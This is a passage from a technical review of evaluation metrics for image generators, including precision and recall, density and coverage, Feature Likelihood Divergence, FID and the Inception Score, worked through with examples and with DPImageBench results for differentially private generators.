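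Recall has the same fault when a synthetic point is an outlier. Suppose the synthetic points are at 0, 1, 2 and 10 and the real ones at 4, 5, 6 and 7. All four real points lie in the ball around the synthetic point at 10, so recall is 1, although the generator has produced nothing close to most of them. This case is probably the more common of the two in practice, since generators often produce a few strange images.

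In *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models*, Naeem, Oh and colleagues (2020) sorted StyleGAN's images by distance from their neighbours and set aside the most isolated ones, which tended to be distorted. Adding these back raised recall by more than 11% for faces and 15% for bedrooms, so distorted images can make a generator appear more diverse.

### Density and coverage

Naeem and colleagues proposed a replacement for each score. Density replaces precision. It counts how many real balls contain each synthetic image, instead of asking whether any ball does:

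density = (1/*kM*) Σⱼ Σᵢ 1[ **y**ⱼ lies in *B*ₖ(**x**ᵢ) ]

A synthetic image that lies only in an outlier's ball adds 1/*k* to the sum, or a fifth at the recommended *k* = 5. With *k* = 1, the point at 5 in the example above would still count in full. An image in a crowded part of the real region can add more than 1, so density can exceed 1, which makes it harder to read as a percentage.

Coverage replaces recall and keeps the balls around the real images, which usually include fewer outliers. It is the share of real images whose ball contains at least one synthetic image:

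coverage = (1/*N*) Σᵢ 1[ at least one **y**ⱼ lies in *B*ₖ(**x**ᵢ) ]

In the reversed example, the balls around 4, 5, 6 and 7 each have a radius of 1 and contain no synthetic points, so coverage is 0, whereas recall was 1. When Naeem and colleagues added the isolated StyleGAN images, coverage rose by less than 2%.

Coverage also responds better than recall when a generator gradually comes to favour one kind of image. Naeem and colleagues tested this with real MNIST digits by raising the share of zeros in the set that stood in for synthetic images. Coverage fell gradually, but recall did not reflect the loss of variety until more than 90% of the digits were zeros, because a few examples of each other digit were enough to keep that part of the region covered.

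Precision and recall are also too low for a perfect generator, which should score close to 1. When Naeem and colleagues drew the real and synthetic sets from the same 64-dimensional Gaussian, precision was 0.68 and recall was 0.67, while density was 1.06 and coverage was 0.97.

For a perfect generator, expected density is exactly 1, and expected coverage can also be calculated in advance. Coverage misses a real image only if its *k* nearest neighbours in the two sets combined are all real. If the sets are large and of equal size, each neighbour is equally likely to be real or synthetic, so the probability of a miss is about 1/2ᵏ. At *k* = 5 the expected coverage is 1 − 1/32, or 0.969, whatever the data look like. Naeem and colleagues used this calculation to choose *k* = 5 with 10,000 images from each set. No such formula exists for precision and recall, whose values for a perfect generator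 depend on the data.

Park and Kim (2023) handle outliers differently in *Probabilistic Precision and Recall Towards Reliable Evaluation of Generative Models*. They give every ball the same radius, based on the average distance to the *k*-th neighbour, and reduce an image's credit as its distance from the centre increases. With their multiplier of 1.2, the radius in the first example is 3.3, and the synthetic point at 5 receives a credit of 0.09 instead of 1.

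### Asymmetry in high dimensions

Precision and recall can also be misleading when there are no outliers. In *Emergent Asymmetry of Precision and Recall for Measuring Fidelity and Diversity*, Khayatkhoei and AbdAlmageed (2023) placed the real points on the surface of a sphere of radius 1 and the synthetic points on the surface of another sphere with the same centre. When the radii differ, the surfaces never touch, so both scores should be close to zero. The scores behaved as expected in two dimensions, but in high dimensions they depended on which sphere was larger.

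This happens because two random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost always nearly perpendicular. Any two real points are therefore about √2, or 1.41, apart, and the ball around each has roughly that radius. By Pythagoras, a synthetic point at distance *r* from the centre is about √(1 + *r*²) from a typical real point. That distance is 1.12 when *r* is 0.5, which puts the synthetic point inside the ball, and 1.49 when *r* is 1.1, which puts it outside. Precision is therefore close to 1 for a synthetic sphere half the size of the real one, but close to 0 for a sphere only 10% too large. Recall follows the opposite pattern because its balls surround the synthetic points.

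Khayatkhoei and AbdAlmageed proved that precision approaches these extremes as the number of dimensions grows, unless the number of images grows exponentially with it. With unlimited images, the balls would shrink and the problem would disappear.

The proof covers only spheres, and real image features have more complicated shapes. To see whether the effect occurs with photographs, Khayatkhoei and AbdAlmageed changed the contrast of training images from CelebA and CIFAR-10 and scored them against test images. Washed-out images with 40% of the normal contrast had higher precision than the unaltered photographs. Badly overexposed images with double the normal contrast had higher recall than the washed-out ones, although both sets contained the same variety of subjects.

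High precision with near-zero recall, which Gong and colleagues found for the private generator DP-GAN, is ambiguous. A generator that repeats a few realistic images many times would produce this pattern, but so would one that makes poor images whose features fall within the region covered by those of real images.

Coverage has the opposite asymmetry to recall, so it does not solve this problem. It is high when the synthetic sphere is inside the real one and low when it is outside. Khayatkhoei and AbdAlmageed therefore define symmetric recall as the lower of recall and coverage, and symmetric precision as the lower of ordinary precision and the share of synthetic images whose own balls contain a real image. On the contrast test, these symmetric versions stayed below 0.5 for both the washed-out and the overexposed pictures.

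### Sanity checks on six pairs of scores

Each of these repairs fixes a particular fault but can introduce new ones. In *Position*, Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar (2025) gathered the known faults into one set of tests and applied it to six pairs of scores: precision and recall; symmetric precision and recall; probabilistic precision and recall; density and coverage; α-precision and β-recall; and precision cover and recall cover. They concluded that all current fidelity and diversity scores are flawed.

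Their tests use artificial data, usually 1,000 real and 1,000 synthetic points, for which the correct behaviour is known. A program marks each score as a pass or fail based on its average over ten repetitions. For most checks, the table gives the number of scores that met a basic criterion, such as falling when they should. For the rescaling check, it gives the number that stayed constant.

| Check | What it tests | Fidelity scores passing (of 6) | Diversity scores passing (of 6) |
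|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted cloud | The synthetic cloud moves past the real one | 6 | 6 |
| Shifted cloud with outlier | The same, with one stray point | 4 | 5 |
| Shifted cloud with extreme values | The same, with an added variable that is sometimes huge in both sets | 6 | 6 |
| Different spread | The synthetic cloud is too narrow or too wide | 3 | 3 |
| Merged groups | One wide synthetic cloud replaces two real ones | 6 | 0 |
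| Missing and invented groups | The synthetic set has too few or too many groups | 3 | 2 |
| Groups lost in turn | Nine of ten groups vanish one by one | 3 | 4 |
| Groups lost together | Nine of ten groups shrink at once | 2 | 3 |
| Concentric spheres | The two surfaces never touch | 2 | 1 |
| Ball and ring | A ring surrounds a ball without touching it | 5 | 1 |
| Overlapping cubes, both sets grow | The score should approach the true overlap | 0 | 0 |
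| Overlapping cubes, synthetic set grows | The same, with the real set fixed | 0 | 0 |
| One different dimension | The sets differ in one dimension among many | 0 | 0 |
| Rounded numbers | One set contains only whole numbers | 0 | 0 |
| Rescaled dimension | A change of units should not affect the score | 5 | 5 |

Räisä and colleagues also checked whether scores came close to 0 or 1 when they should, and whether they stabilized by 1,000 points. Of the 30 criteria for each score, precision passed 11. Recall passed 9, five of them basic criteria and four about coming close to 0 or 1. Density passed 18, more than any other score, and coverage passed 13.

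Several of the universal failures come from measuring straight-line distances in high dimensions. In the check with one different dimension, the two clouds are six standard deviations apart in that dimension, so they hardly overlap. But with 1,000 identical dimensions added, the average squared distance between two points from the same cloud is about 2,000, and the separation adds only 36, which is too little for the balls to separate the clouds.

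The cubes show a similar effect. Both have sides of length 1 and they share 20% of their volume, so under one theoretical definition both scores should be 20%. In 64 dimensions, a shift of only 2.5% along each side reduces the overlap to 20%. The points are much further apart than this shift, so the scores cannot show where the boundary is.

Räisä and colleagues test the scores on simple shapes such as cubes and rings, which are not used to evaluate image generators. They argue that simple data isolate one fault at a time, and that a score which fails in simple settings is unlikely to work in complicated ones. This is a persuasive warning, but the checks do not show how often each fault affects image features. Some checks also have little relevance to images, such as the one with rounded numbers, which they designed for tables of data.

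They accept that an imperfect score can be useful. They advise using these scores only to compare generators, never to call one good in absolute terms, and calculating several to see whether the results lead to the same conclusion. Where missing or invented groups matter, they prefer ordinary precision and the probabilistic pair. Where outliers matter, they advise against ordinary precision and recall.

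### Which definition DPImageBench uses

Gong and colleagues describe precision and recall in DPImageBench differently from the 2019 paper. For precision, they find the nearest real image to each synthetic image in Inception-v3 feature space and count a match if the distance is below a specified threshold. For recall, they do the same for each real image. On this description, every ball has the same radius, so *k* is not used.

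In the one-dimensional example, a threshold of 1 would make the real region run from −1 to 3 and from 9 to 11. The synthetic point at 5 would no longer count as faithful, so the outlier fault would disappear. But the result would depend on the chosen threshold, and the same threshold would apply to crowded and sparse parts of the feature space.

The code points to the 2019 definition instead. For FLD, Gong and colleagues refer to the software package released by Jiralerspong and colleagues, which also calculates precision and recall. For these scores, the package's users set a number of neighbours, not a distance. Microsoft's *Source code for pe.callback.common.compute_precision_recall* uses the same package for Private Evolution, one of the methods in DPImageBench. It cites the 2019 paper and gives the package's defaults as *k* = 4 for precision and *k* = 5 for recall.

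If DPImageBench also relies on those defaults, its precision and recall are vulnerable to the outlier fault, contrary to what the written description suggests. The two metrics would also use different ball sizes, neither matching the original *k* = 3. The benchmark could still compare its generators fairly, but its values should not be compared with those from papers that use another *k*.

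## Feature Likelihood Divergence: adding a penalty for copying

A copycat, which simply outputs its training images, has an FID of 0 and perfect precision and recall against the training set.

A model that merely reproduces its training images can get an excellent FID even when it is scored against held-out images. Jiralerspong and colleagues compared such a copycat with leading generators of 2023 on CIFAR-10, using DINOv2 features and the 10,000 test images as the reference set, and the copycat had the best FID. CIFAR-10's training and test photographs come from the same source, so their feature means and covariances nearly match, while those of newly generated images always differ slightly from the test set's.

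FLD measures how well a density built on the synthetic images predicts real images that the generator never saw. The density is designed so that a copy of a training image contributes almost nothing to that prediction.

### How FLD is calculated

The calculation needs training images, held-out images and synthetic images, and has four steps:

1. Turn every image into a feature vector with *d* numbers.
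2. Place a Gaussian bump on each synthetic image and average the bumps to get a density.
3. Adjust the width of each bump separately, so that the density fits the training images as well as possible.
4. Calculate how much probability the finished density gives to the held-out images.

If **y**₁ to **y**_M are the feature vectors of the synthetic images and σⱼ is the width of the bump on **y**ⱼ, the density at a point **x** is

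*p*(**x**) = (1/*M*) Σⱼ (2πσⱼ²)^(−*d*/2) exp( −‖**x** − **y**ⱼ‖² / 2σⱼ² )

and the score is

FLD = −(100/*d*) × [average of log *p*(**x**) over the held-out images] − *C*

Dividing by *d* gives a value per feature, and the factor of 100 makes the numbers easier to read. The constant *C* sets the zero point.

The penalty for copying comes from the third step. Density estimates of this kind usually give every bump the same width, so a bump on a copied image looks like any other. FLD fits each width to the training images instead. Suppose one synthetic image lies at a distance δ from a training image and only its bump accounts for that image. Apart from a constant, the log-density at the training image is

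−*d* log σ − δ²/(2σ²)

The first term favours a narrow bump because it is taller, while the second favours a wide one because the bump has to reach the training image. The best balance is σ = δ/√*d*, so halving the distance halves the width. For an exact copy, the distance is zero and the bump becomes an infinitely tall spike. Jiralerspong and colleagues proved a more general result for a whole set of synthetic images, in which each fitted width shrinks at least in proportion to the distance to the nearest training image.

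A spike on a training image is useless for predicting any other image. Take a single feature, a training image at 0 and a held-out image at 1, and compare three possible positions for one synthetic image:

| Position of synthetic image | Fitted width | Distance to held-out image | Negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 4.7 |
| −0.1 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 59.1 |
| −0.01 | 0.01 | 1.01 | 5,097 |

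The near-copy in the last row is the closest of the three to the held-out image but has by far the worst result, because its bump is too narrow to reach that image.

The software has to fit thousands of widths together. Jiralerspong and colleagues use 10,000 synthetic images and improve the widths step by step. The widths usually stabilize in fewer than ten steps, but they are not guaranteed to be the best possible values. The researchers also give every training image a small minimum likelihood, because a set of mostly copies would otherwise leave the other training images with almost no probability and disturb the fitting.

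The constant *C* is chosen so that an ideal generator, which draws new images from the true distribution, scores zero. Since no such generator exists, Jiralerspong and colleagues split the training set in two, treat one part as the ideal generator's output and use the other to fit the widths. They set *C* from the resulting density's score on the held-out images. All generators tested on the same data share this constant, so it does not affect their ranking.

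Jiralerspong and colleagues say on their software page that FLD ranges from roughly 0 to 100. They also explain how to use it without a test set, by holding back a small part of the training images. This makes the score less sensitive to copying, because a generator that has memorised those images gives them a high likelihood.

### The generalization gap

The same density can show whether a generator favours its training images. Jiralerspong and colleagues calculate FLD twice, once with the training images in the final step and once with the held-out images, and subtract:

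generalization gap = FLD(training) − FLD(held-out)

A negative gap, defined as overfitting, means that the density predicts the training images better than the held-out ones. Unlike FLD itself, the gap is a poor measure of image quality. ACGAN-Mod, an older GAN, had the worst FLD of eight generators on CIFAR-10 but a slightly positive gap of 0.10.

The fitted bumps can also help identify individual copies. A very tall bump on a training image means that a synthetic image lies almost on top of it. When the researchers sorted CIFAR-10 images this way, they found near-copies from every generator they examined. One car appeared especially often, and the training set contains several copies of it.

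### Tests with edited, duplicated and copied images

Jiralerspong and colleagues tested whether FLD responds to fidelity, diversity and novelty by altering sets of synthetic images in ways that should each affect mainly one of the three. Most of these tests used DINOv2 features and images from PFGM++, a generator related to diffusion models.

The fidelity test applied edits that viewers would barely notice to PFGM++ images: a very light blur, a small reduction in the number of colour levels and high-quality JPEG compression. These edits should hardly change a measure of visible quality, but FID rose sharply. The unedited images had an FID of about 80, compared with 109 for StyleGAN-XL and 179 for StyleGAN2-ADA, two GANs. After the edits, their FID was worse than StyleGAN-XL's and in some cases worse than StyleGAN2-ADA's. FLD barely changed for the blur and the colour reduction, and got somewhat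 worse for the compression. Obvious changes, such as cropping and rotation, made both scores much worse.

They tested how FLD responds to diversity in two ways. They first varied how many of CIFAR-10's ten classes the synthetic set contained, and FLD improved as they included more. They then kept only a fraction of the synthetic images and replaced the rest with near-duplicates of the ones they kept. FLD got worse as the number of duplicates rose. Both patterns held for all the generators they tried.

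For novelty, they gradually replaced synthetic images with training images. Because exact copies would be easy to find, they applied the same alteration, such as a blur or a colour change, to the synthetic and the copied images. Fidelity and diversity therefore stayed roughly constant while the share of copies rose. They compared four ways of detecting this:

| Measure | What it compares | Result |
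|---|---|---|
| Generalization gap in FLD | Likelihood of training and held-out images | Detected copying under every alteration, less clearly under large ones |
| Gap in FID | FID against training and test images | Usually moved in the right direction, but fluctuated and changed little |
| C_T test | Distances from synthetic and test images to the training images | Missed copying under the largest alterations and needed many copies |
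| AuthPct | Share of synthetic images that count as authentic | Moved in the right direction, but classed no set as overfitted |

This is good evidence that the gap detects widespread copying, but weaker evidence about FLD as people usually report it, because the comparison used the gap rather than the FLD score.

In a smaller, more direct test of the score, Jiralerspong and colleagues drew 3,000 points from two interlocking crescents and used 2,000 as training data and 1,000 as test data. They made synthetic points by adding random noise to training points. With a lot of noise, the points missed the crescents, and both FLD and FID against the test data were poor, but both improved as the noise decreased. When the noise was so small that the synthetic points were practically copies, FLD got worse again, while FID stayed low.

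All of these tests come from the people who designed the score. The alterations were also artificial, whereas a trained generator may lose fidelity, diversity and novelty at the same time.

### Whether FLD is a measure of fidelity

FLD combines fidelity, diversity and novelty into a single number. To test how much each property affects it, Jiralerspong and colleagues started with good synthetic images and changed two properties at a time. They reduced fidelity by blurring the images more strongly, diversity by adding duplicates, and novelty by including more training images. Fidelity had the largest effect on FLD and novelty the smallest, except that FLD became very high when every image was a copy.

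They consider this order sensible because blurred images are useless however varied they are, users can delete duplicates, and a generator that sometimes copies can still produce useful new images. That argument suits someone who wants a supply of pictures, but it suits a hospital less well because a single copied scan could compromise a patient's privacy. The order also depends on how much of each defect the test introduces, since no common unit relates a degree of blur to a percentage of duplicates.

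The formula helps to explain why novelty counts for so little. If half the synthetic images are exact copies, their bumps add almost nothing to the density at the held-out images but still count in the average. If the other half cover the held-out images as well as a full set without copies would, the density falls by half and the log-likelihood by log 2, or 0.69. With the 2,048 features of Inception-v3, this raises FLD by only 100 × 0.69/2,048, or about 0.03. The real increase would be larger because some held-out images would lose their closest synthetic neighbour, but a loss of variety without copying would have the same effect. The density collapses only when every synthetic image is a copy.

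A low FLD therefore does not rule out copying. On both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the model with the best FLD also had the most negative generalization gap. These models were PFGM++ on CIFAR-10 (FLD 4.58, gap −0.35) and the diffusion model DiT-XL-2 on ImageNet (FLD 1.98, gap −0.99). Jiralerspong and colleagues call the overfitting on CIFAR-10 benign because the generators still predicted held-out images well.

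FLD is even less informative about rare copies. If 60 of 60,000 synthetic images were exact copies of patients' scans, the same calculation would give an increase of about 0.00005. *From Easy to Hard++* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2026), which presents a private generator called FETA-Pro, mistakenly expands FLD as "Fréchet Leakage Distance" while citing the paper that introduced Feature Likelihood Divergence. That name is misleading because the score involves no Fréchet distance and does not measure how much private information the images leak. Jiralerspong and colleagues originally called it the Feature Likelihood Score, or FLS.

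Gong and colleagues use FLD to measure novelty in DPImageBench. Their thirteen generators are all differentially private, so large-scale copying should be rare. Differences in FLD between the generators probably reflect fidelity and diversity much more than novelty. The generalization gap would better separate novelty from fidelity and diversity, but the benchmark's fidelity tables do not include it.

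FLD partly measures fidelity, which may well be its largest component. But a better FLD does not show that individual images look more realistic, since the generator might instead have covered a missing class. Precision is more specific to fidelity, despite its faults. Jiralerspong and colleagues also offer a version of FLD that scores images individually. It places the bumps on held-out real images, fits their widths to the training images and calculates the likelihood of each synthetic image. On CIFAR-10, the higher-scoring half of recent generators' images generally looked good, while many in the lower half were obviously fake. Jiralerspong and colleagues warn that the result depends on the feature space, because images in some classes naturally lie closer together and so receive higher likelihoods.

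### Negative values on Camelyon

FLD is meant to be zero for an ideal generator, so values well below zero need an explanation. Gong and colleagues interpret a negative value as a sign that the synthetic images outperform the originals. PDP-Diffusion, a diffusion model that first trains on public images and then on the private ones, had an FLD of −5.9 on Camelyon, a dataset of microscope images of lymph-node tissue labelled for the presence of cancer. Gong and colleagues concluded that the model's images were of higher quality than the originals by this metric.

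Seven of the thirteen generators had a negative FLD on Camelyon:

| Generator | FLD | FID | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDP-Diffusion | −5.9 | 6.1 | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| DP-LoRA | −5.09 | 36.8 | 0.35 | 0.51 |
| PrivImage | −4.76 | 10.1 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| DP-FETA | −4.4 | 27.8 | 0.72 | 0.31 |
| DP-LDM (SD) | −4.22 | 15.3 | 0.46 | 0.68 |
| DPDM | −2.71 | 29.2 | 0.74 | 0.29 |
| DP-LDM | −0.21 | 45.4 | 0.32 | 0.43 |

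The other columns make the interpretation hard to accept. About two-thirds of DP-LDM's images fall outside the region of real images, yet its FLD is slightly better than an ideal generator's should be. DP-LoRA beats PrivImage on FLD but is worse on FID, precision and recall. (The text of DPImageBench gives PrivImage an FLD of −5.09 and a classification accuracy of 87.0%, but its tables give both figures to DP-LoRA.)

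Classification results do not support the claim either. A classifier trained on PDP-Diffusion's images labelled 84.8% of the real test images correctly, compared with 87.0% for one trained on DP-LoRA's images and 87.7% for one trained on real images.

The interpretation also conflicts with what FLD estimates. Jiralerspong and colleagues describe it as essentially an estimate, up to a constant factor, of the KL divergence between the real and synthetic distributions. A KL divergence is zero when the two distributions match exactly and is never negative, so a clearly negative FLD points to a problem with the estimate or its zero point.

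The most likely cause is *C*, which is calculated from real training images on the assumption that they are as good as new draws from the distribution of the held-out images. If the two sets differ systematically, the training images predict the held-out ones badly. The benchmark for an ideal generator is then too easy, and a flawed generator can beat it.

A simplified case with one feature and one bump for each set shows how this can happen. The real training images have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A poor generator has the right mean, but its images are three times too scattered. The table gives the average log-likelihood of the held-out images, where higher is better:

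| Source of the density | Held-out images centred at 0 | Held-out images centred at 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Real training images | −1.42 | −5.92 |
| Overly scattered synthetic images | −2.07 | −2.57 |

The real images predict the held-out images better than the poor generator's images do, unless the held-out images have shifted away from the training images. In that case, the generator's images predict them better, because they are scattered and some happen to fall nearby. Subtracting *C* would then make the generator's FLD negative.

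Camelyon probably has a shift of this kind. WILDS, a collection of datasets for testing models under changed conditions, includes a version of Camelyon with tissue from five hospitals. The training and test images come from different hospitals, and differences in how hospitals stain tissue change how the images look. WILDS's *Get started* guide lists two separate validation sets, "val" and "id_val", where "id" stands for in-distribution. The user jxie's *camelyon17* on the data-sharing platform Hugging Face lists approximately 302,000 training images, 33,600 in-distribution validation images, 34,900 out-of-distribution validation images and 85,100 out-of-distribution test images.

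DPImageBench divides Camelyon into 269,538 training, 32,898 validation and 34,904 test images. Its training and validation sets together contain 302,436 images. In their 2026 paper on FETA-Pro, Gong and colleagues report the same number of training images for Camelyon, along with 34,904 validation images and 85,054 test images. Because the sizes match exactly, the benchmark's test set almost certainly consists of WILDS's out-of-distribution validation images, which come from a different hospital than the training images.

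Results on other datasets fit this explanation. MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10 have no comparable change between training and test images, and none of the thirteen generators had a negative FLD on them. The lowest values were 2.7, 4.3 and 2.7, respectively.

Jiralerspong and colleagues had already found negative values for four of six ImageNet generators when they used Inception-v3 features, the lowest being −0.92. With DINOv2 features, all six scores were positive. They suggested that Inception-v3 responds differently to ImageNet's training images because it learned from them. This explanation differs from the one proposed for Camelyon, but the effect on *C* is the same because the training images are again a poor substitute for new ones.

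A change of hospital would move the zero point and could also alter the ranking, because a generator whose images are too scattered might gain more from the change than one that reproduces the training hospitals accurately. This may be why DP-LoRA comes out ahead of PrivImage. The change of hospital would also distort the generalization gap, since a generator that had copied nothing would still predict tissue from its training hospitals better than tissue from a new one.

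Researchers could test whether the hospital shift causes the negative values by recalculating FLD with DPImageBench's 32,898 validation images as the held-out set. These images appear to come from the same hospitals as the training images, so the negative values should largely disappear if the shift is the cause. If they remain, something else must be causing them, perhaps the feature extractor or the way the software estimates *C*.

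## Whether the five scores rank the same images alike

In the DPImageBench results of Gong and colleagues, FID and FLD rank the generators in nearly the same order. Rankings by precision, recall and the Inception Score agree with FID's on some datasets and differ sharply on others.

### How the benchmark works

The benchmark's seven datasets are MNIST, CIFAR-10, CelebA, Camelyon, FashionMNIST (grayscale pictures of clothing), CIFAR-100 (small colour photographs in 100 classes) and EuroSAT (satellite images). Gong and colleagues shrank the larger images to 32×32 pixels and used networks of similar size for the generators they trained, so that differences would come mainly from the methods.

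Every generator had to stay within the same privacy budget, ε. Under this budget, adding or removing one training image can change the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^ε, apart from a small allowance for failure. A smaller budget therefore means stronger privacy. The main fidelity results use ε = 10, which permits a factor of about 22,000.

The generators fall into five groups:

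- DP-MERF, DP-NTK and DP-Kernel train a generator to match noisy statistics of the private images.
- GS-WGAN and DP-GAN are GANs with noise added during training.
- DPDM and DP-FETA are diffusion models trained with noise. DP-FETA starts with noisy averages of many private images before it moves on to the images themselves.
- PDP-Diffusion, PrivImage, DP-LDM and DP-LoRA are diffusion models that first train on ImageNet. PrivImage uses only the 5% of ImageNet that best matches the private data. DP-LDM appears twice, once working on compressed images and once as a standard diffusion model, labelled "SD".
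- Private Evolution (PE) never trains on the private images. A model trained on ImageNet proposes pictures, each private image votes for the most similar one, and the model makes variations of the winners after noise has blurred the vote counts.

### Scores on MNIST and CIFAR-10

The tables list the generators from best to worst FID. The last column shows how accurately a classifier trained only on the synthetic images classifies real test images.

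MNIST:

| Generator | FID | IS | Precision | Recall | FLD | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PrivImage | 2.3 | 2.16 | 0.62 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 97.8 |
| DP-FETA | 3.4 | 2.09 | 0.66 | 0.77 | 2.7 | 98.1 |
| PDP-Diffusion | 3.8 | 2.87 | 0.61 | 0.82 | 3.4 | 97.4 |
| DPDM | 4.4 | 2.07 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 3.3 | 97.7 |
| DP-LDM (SD) | 18.7 | 2.23 | 0.21 | 0.77 | 12.2 | 94.4 |
| DP-GAN | 30.3 | 2.06 | 0.19 | 0.22 | 15.0 | 92.7 |
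| DP-Kernel | 38.9 | 2.19 | 0.24 | 0.02 | 17.8 | 93.6 |
| PE | 45.3 | 2.79 | 0.08 | 0.28 | 25.6 | 32.7 |
| GS-WGAN | 47.7 | 2.37 | 0.13 | 0.01 | 25.4 | 75.3 |
| DP-NTK | 69.2 | 2.18 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 25.5 | 91.3 |
| DP-LoRA | 95.4 | 1.85 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 32.1 | 97.1 |
| DP-LDM | 99.1 | 1.85 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 32.1 | 95.5 |
| DP-MERF | 106.3 | 2.64 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 34.9 | 81.3 |

CIFAR-10:

| Generator | FID | IS | Precision | Recall | FLD | Accuracy (%) |
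|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PE | 9.2 | 14.97 | 0.59 | 0.54 | 2.7 | 75.3 |
| PrivImage | 13.1 | 8.41 | 0.56 | 0.63 | 5.1 | 78.4 |
| PDP-Diffusion | 18.4 | 8.11 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 7.2 | 70.1 |
| DP-LDM (SD) | 19.8 | 8.14 | 0.48 | 0.68 | 9.0 | 69.9 |
| DP-LoRA | 27.8 | 7.64 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 9.3 | 77.2 |
| DP-LDM | 47.4 | 6.40 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 14.1 | 64.8 |
| DPDM | 110.1 | 3.12 | 0.59 | 0.04 | 19.4 | 36.8 |
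| DP-FETA | 114.0 | 3.30 | 0.63 | 0.02 | 18.6 | 43.3 |
| DP-GAN | 138.7 | 2.65 | 0.67 | 0.01 | 22.5 | 30.5 |
| DP-Kernel | 161.4 | 3.69 | 0.18 | 0.00 | 27.2 | 25.1 |
| GS-WGAN | 194.4 | 2.34 | 0.17 | 0.00 | 31.1 | 21.3 |
| DP-MERF | 214.1 | 3.06 | 0.25 | 0.00 | 32.1 | 29.0 |
| DP-NTK | 346.9 | 1.59 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 41.7 | 28.2 |

Gong and colleagues do not report rank correlations, but their tables contain everything necessary to calculate them. Below are each score's Spearman correlations with FID on four of the datasets, with tied generators sharing their average rank:

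| Score | MNIST | FashionMNIST | Camelyon | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception Score | 0.07 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.93 |
| Precision | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.52 |
| Recall | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| FLD | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.99 |

Each coefficient comes from thirteen single runs, one for each generator, so the second decimal place means little. Two unrelated rankings of thirteen items would reach a correlation of about 0.48 one time in twenty, and the coefficient for precision on CIFAR-10 is barely above that. The generators are also not independent of each other. PrivImage and PDP-Diffusion, for example, both build on DPDM.

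FLD probably agrees closely with FID because both get worse when a synthetic set lacks either fidelity or diversity. Precision and recall each mainly measure one of these, and they correlate at only 0.63 on MNIST and 0.38 on CIFAR-10.

### The Inception Score on digits and satellite images

DP-MERF ranks last on MNIST by FID and FLD but third by the Inception Score. PrivImage has the best FID and recall but ranks eighth by the Inception Score. The Inception Score uses a classifier trained on ImageNet, which has no classes for digits, so a high score on MNIST does not mean that the images look like handwriting. Irregular artefacts may well spread the classifier's predictions over more classes than clean digits do.

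Three of the four generators with an FID below 5 have Inception Scores between 2.07 and 2.16, which suggests that real digits would also score about 2.1. If so, a generator with a much higher score would be departing from the real data. The fourth generator, PDP-Diffusion, has an FID of 3.8 and an Inception Score of 2.87. Changing that score alone to 2.1 would change the correlation between Inception Score and FID from 0.07 to about −0.10.

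The lack of agreement does not depend on that entry alone. In their later paper on FETA-Pro, Gong and colleagues report scores for eight generators at the stricter budget of ε = 1. On MNIST, the rank correlation between FID and the Inception Score is 0.02. DP-MERF has the highest Inception Score of the eight but the second-worst FID.

PE shows the same problem on colour images. It has the highest Inception Score on six of the seven datasets, including EuroSAT, where it scores 8.16. But its precision on EuroSAT is 0.08, so very few of its images fall in the region of real satellite images. PDP-Diffusion has an Inception Score of only 3.39 on EuroSAT, but its precision is 0.57 and its FID is about half of PE's (24.2 against 48.1).

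PE probably gets high Inception Scores because its images come from a model trained only on ImageNet, the dataset Inception-v3 learned to classify, so the network can label them confidently and assign them a wide variety of labels. This helps PE even on CIFAR-10, where its images do resemble the data. It scores 14.97 there, well above the 9.74 to 11.24 that Barratt and Sharma measured for real photographs.

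Gong and colleagues warn that the Inception Score makes sense only for natural images and say they include it elsewhere for completeness. Even so, they rely on this score to describe PE's images as having high "practical quality". For EuroSAT and Camelyon, where PE's precision is 0.08 and 0.01, it is safer to interpret the score as showing that the images suit the classifier.

### High precision with low recall

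DP-GAN has the highest precision on CIFAR-10, 0.67, but its recall is only 0.01, and its FID of 138.7 is worse than that of eight other generators. We cannot tell from the other results whether its images are repetitive or simply poor, because either fault could explain its low Inception Score and the weak classifier trained on its images.

A cleaner comparison comes from DPDM and PDP-Diffusion, which are the same method except that PDP-Diffusion first trains on ImageNet. In each cell below, the value for DPDM comes first:

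| Dataset | FID | Precision | Recall | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 4.4 → 3.8 | 0.63 → 0.61 | 0.73 → 0.82 | 97.7 → 97.4 |
| FashionMNIST | 17.1 → 6.2 | 0.54 → 0.53 | 0.38 → 0.71 | 85.6 → 85.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 110.1 → 18.4 | 0.59 → 0.50 | 0.04 → 0.66 | 36.8 → 70.1 |
| EuroSAT | 168.8 → 24.2 | 0.61 → 0.57 | 0.10 → 0.61 | 72.8 → 73.8 |
| CelebA | 28.8 → 8.1 | 0.60 → 0.53 | 0.15 → 0.61 | 91.8 → 94.0 |
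| Camelyon | 29.2 → 6.1 | 0.74 → 0.62 | 0.29 → 0.69 | 79.5 → 84.8 |

On CIFAR-100, too, precision fell from 0.68 with DPDM to 0.53 with PDP-Diffusion, while recall rose from almost nothing to 0.64. On all seven datasets, DPDM had the higher precision and PDP-Diffusion had the better FID and recall. A pattern this consistent is unlikely to be due to chance, but it doesn't prove that DPDM's individual images look better, since washed-out images can also have high precision.

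The results for FETA-Pro contain a similar conflict. This method extends DP-FETA with an extra stage of training on texture-like features of the private images. At ε = 10, Gong and colleagues report these changes from DP-FETA to FETA-Pro:

| Dataset | FID | IS | Precision | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 3.4 → 2.5 | 2.09 → 2.08 | 0.66 → 0.69 | 98.1 → 98.6 |
| FashionMNIST | 13.3 → 11.6 | 3.93 → 3.97 | 0.60 → 0.61 | 87.3 → 88.1 |
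| CIFAR-10 | 95.3 → 69.0 | 3.30 → 4.46 | 0.63 → 0.48 | 43.3 → 47.0 |
| CelebA | 24.8 → 20.0 | 2.30 → 2.36 | 0.63 → 0.61 | 94.2 → 95.2 |
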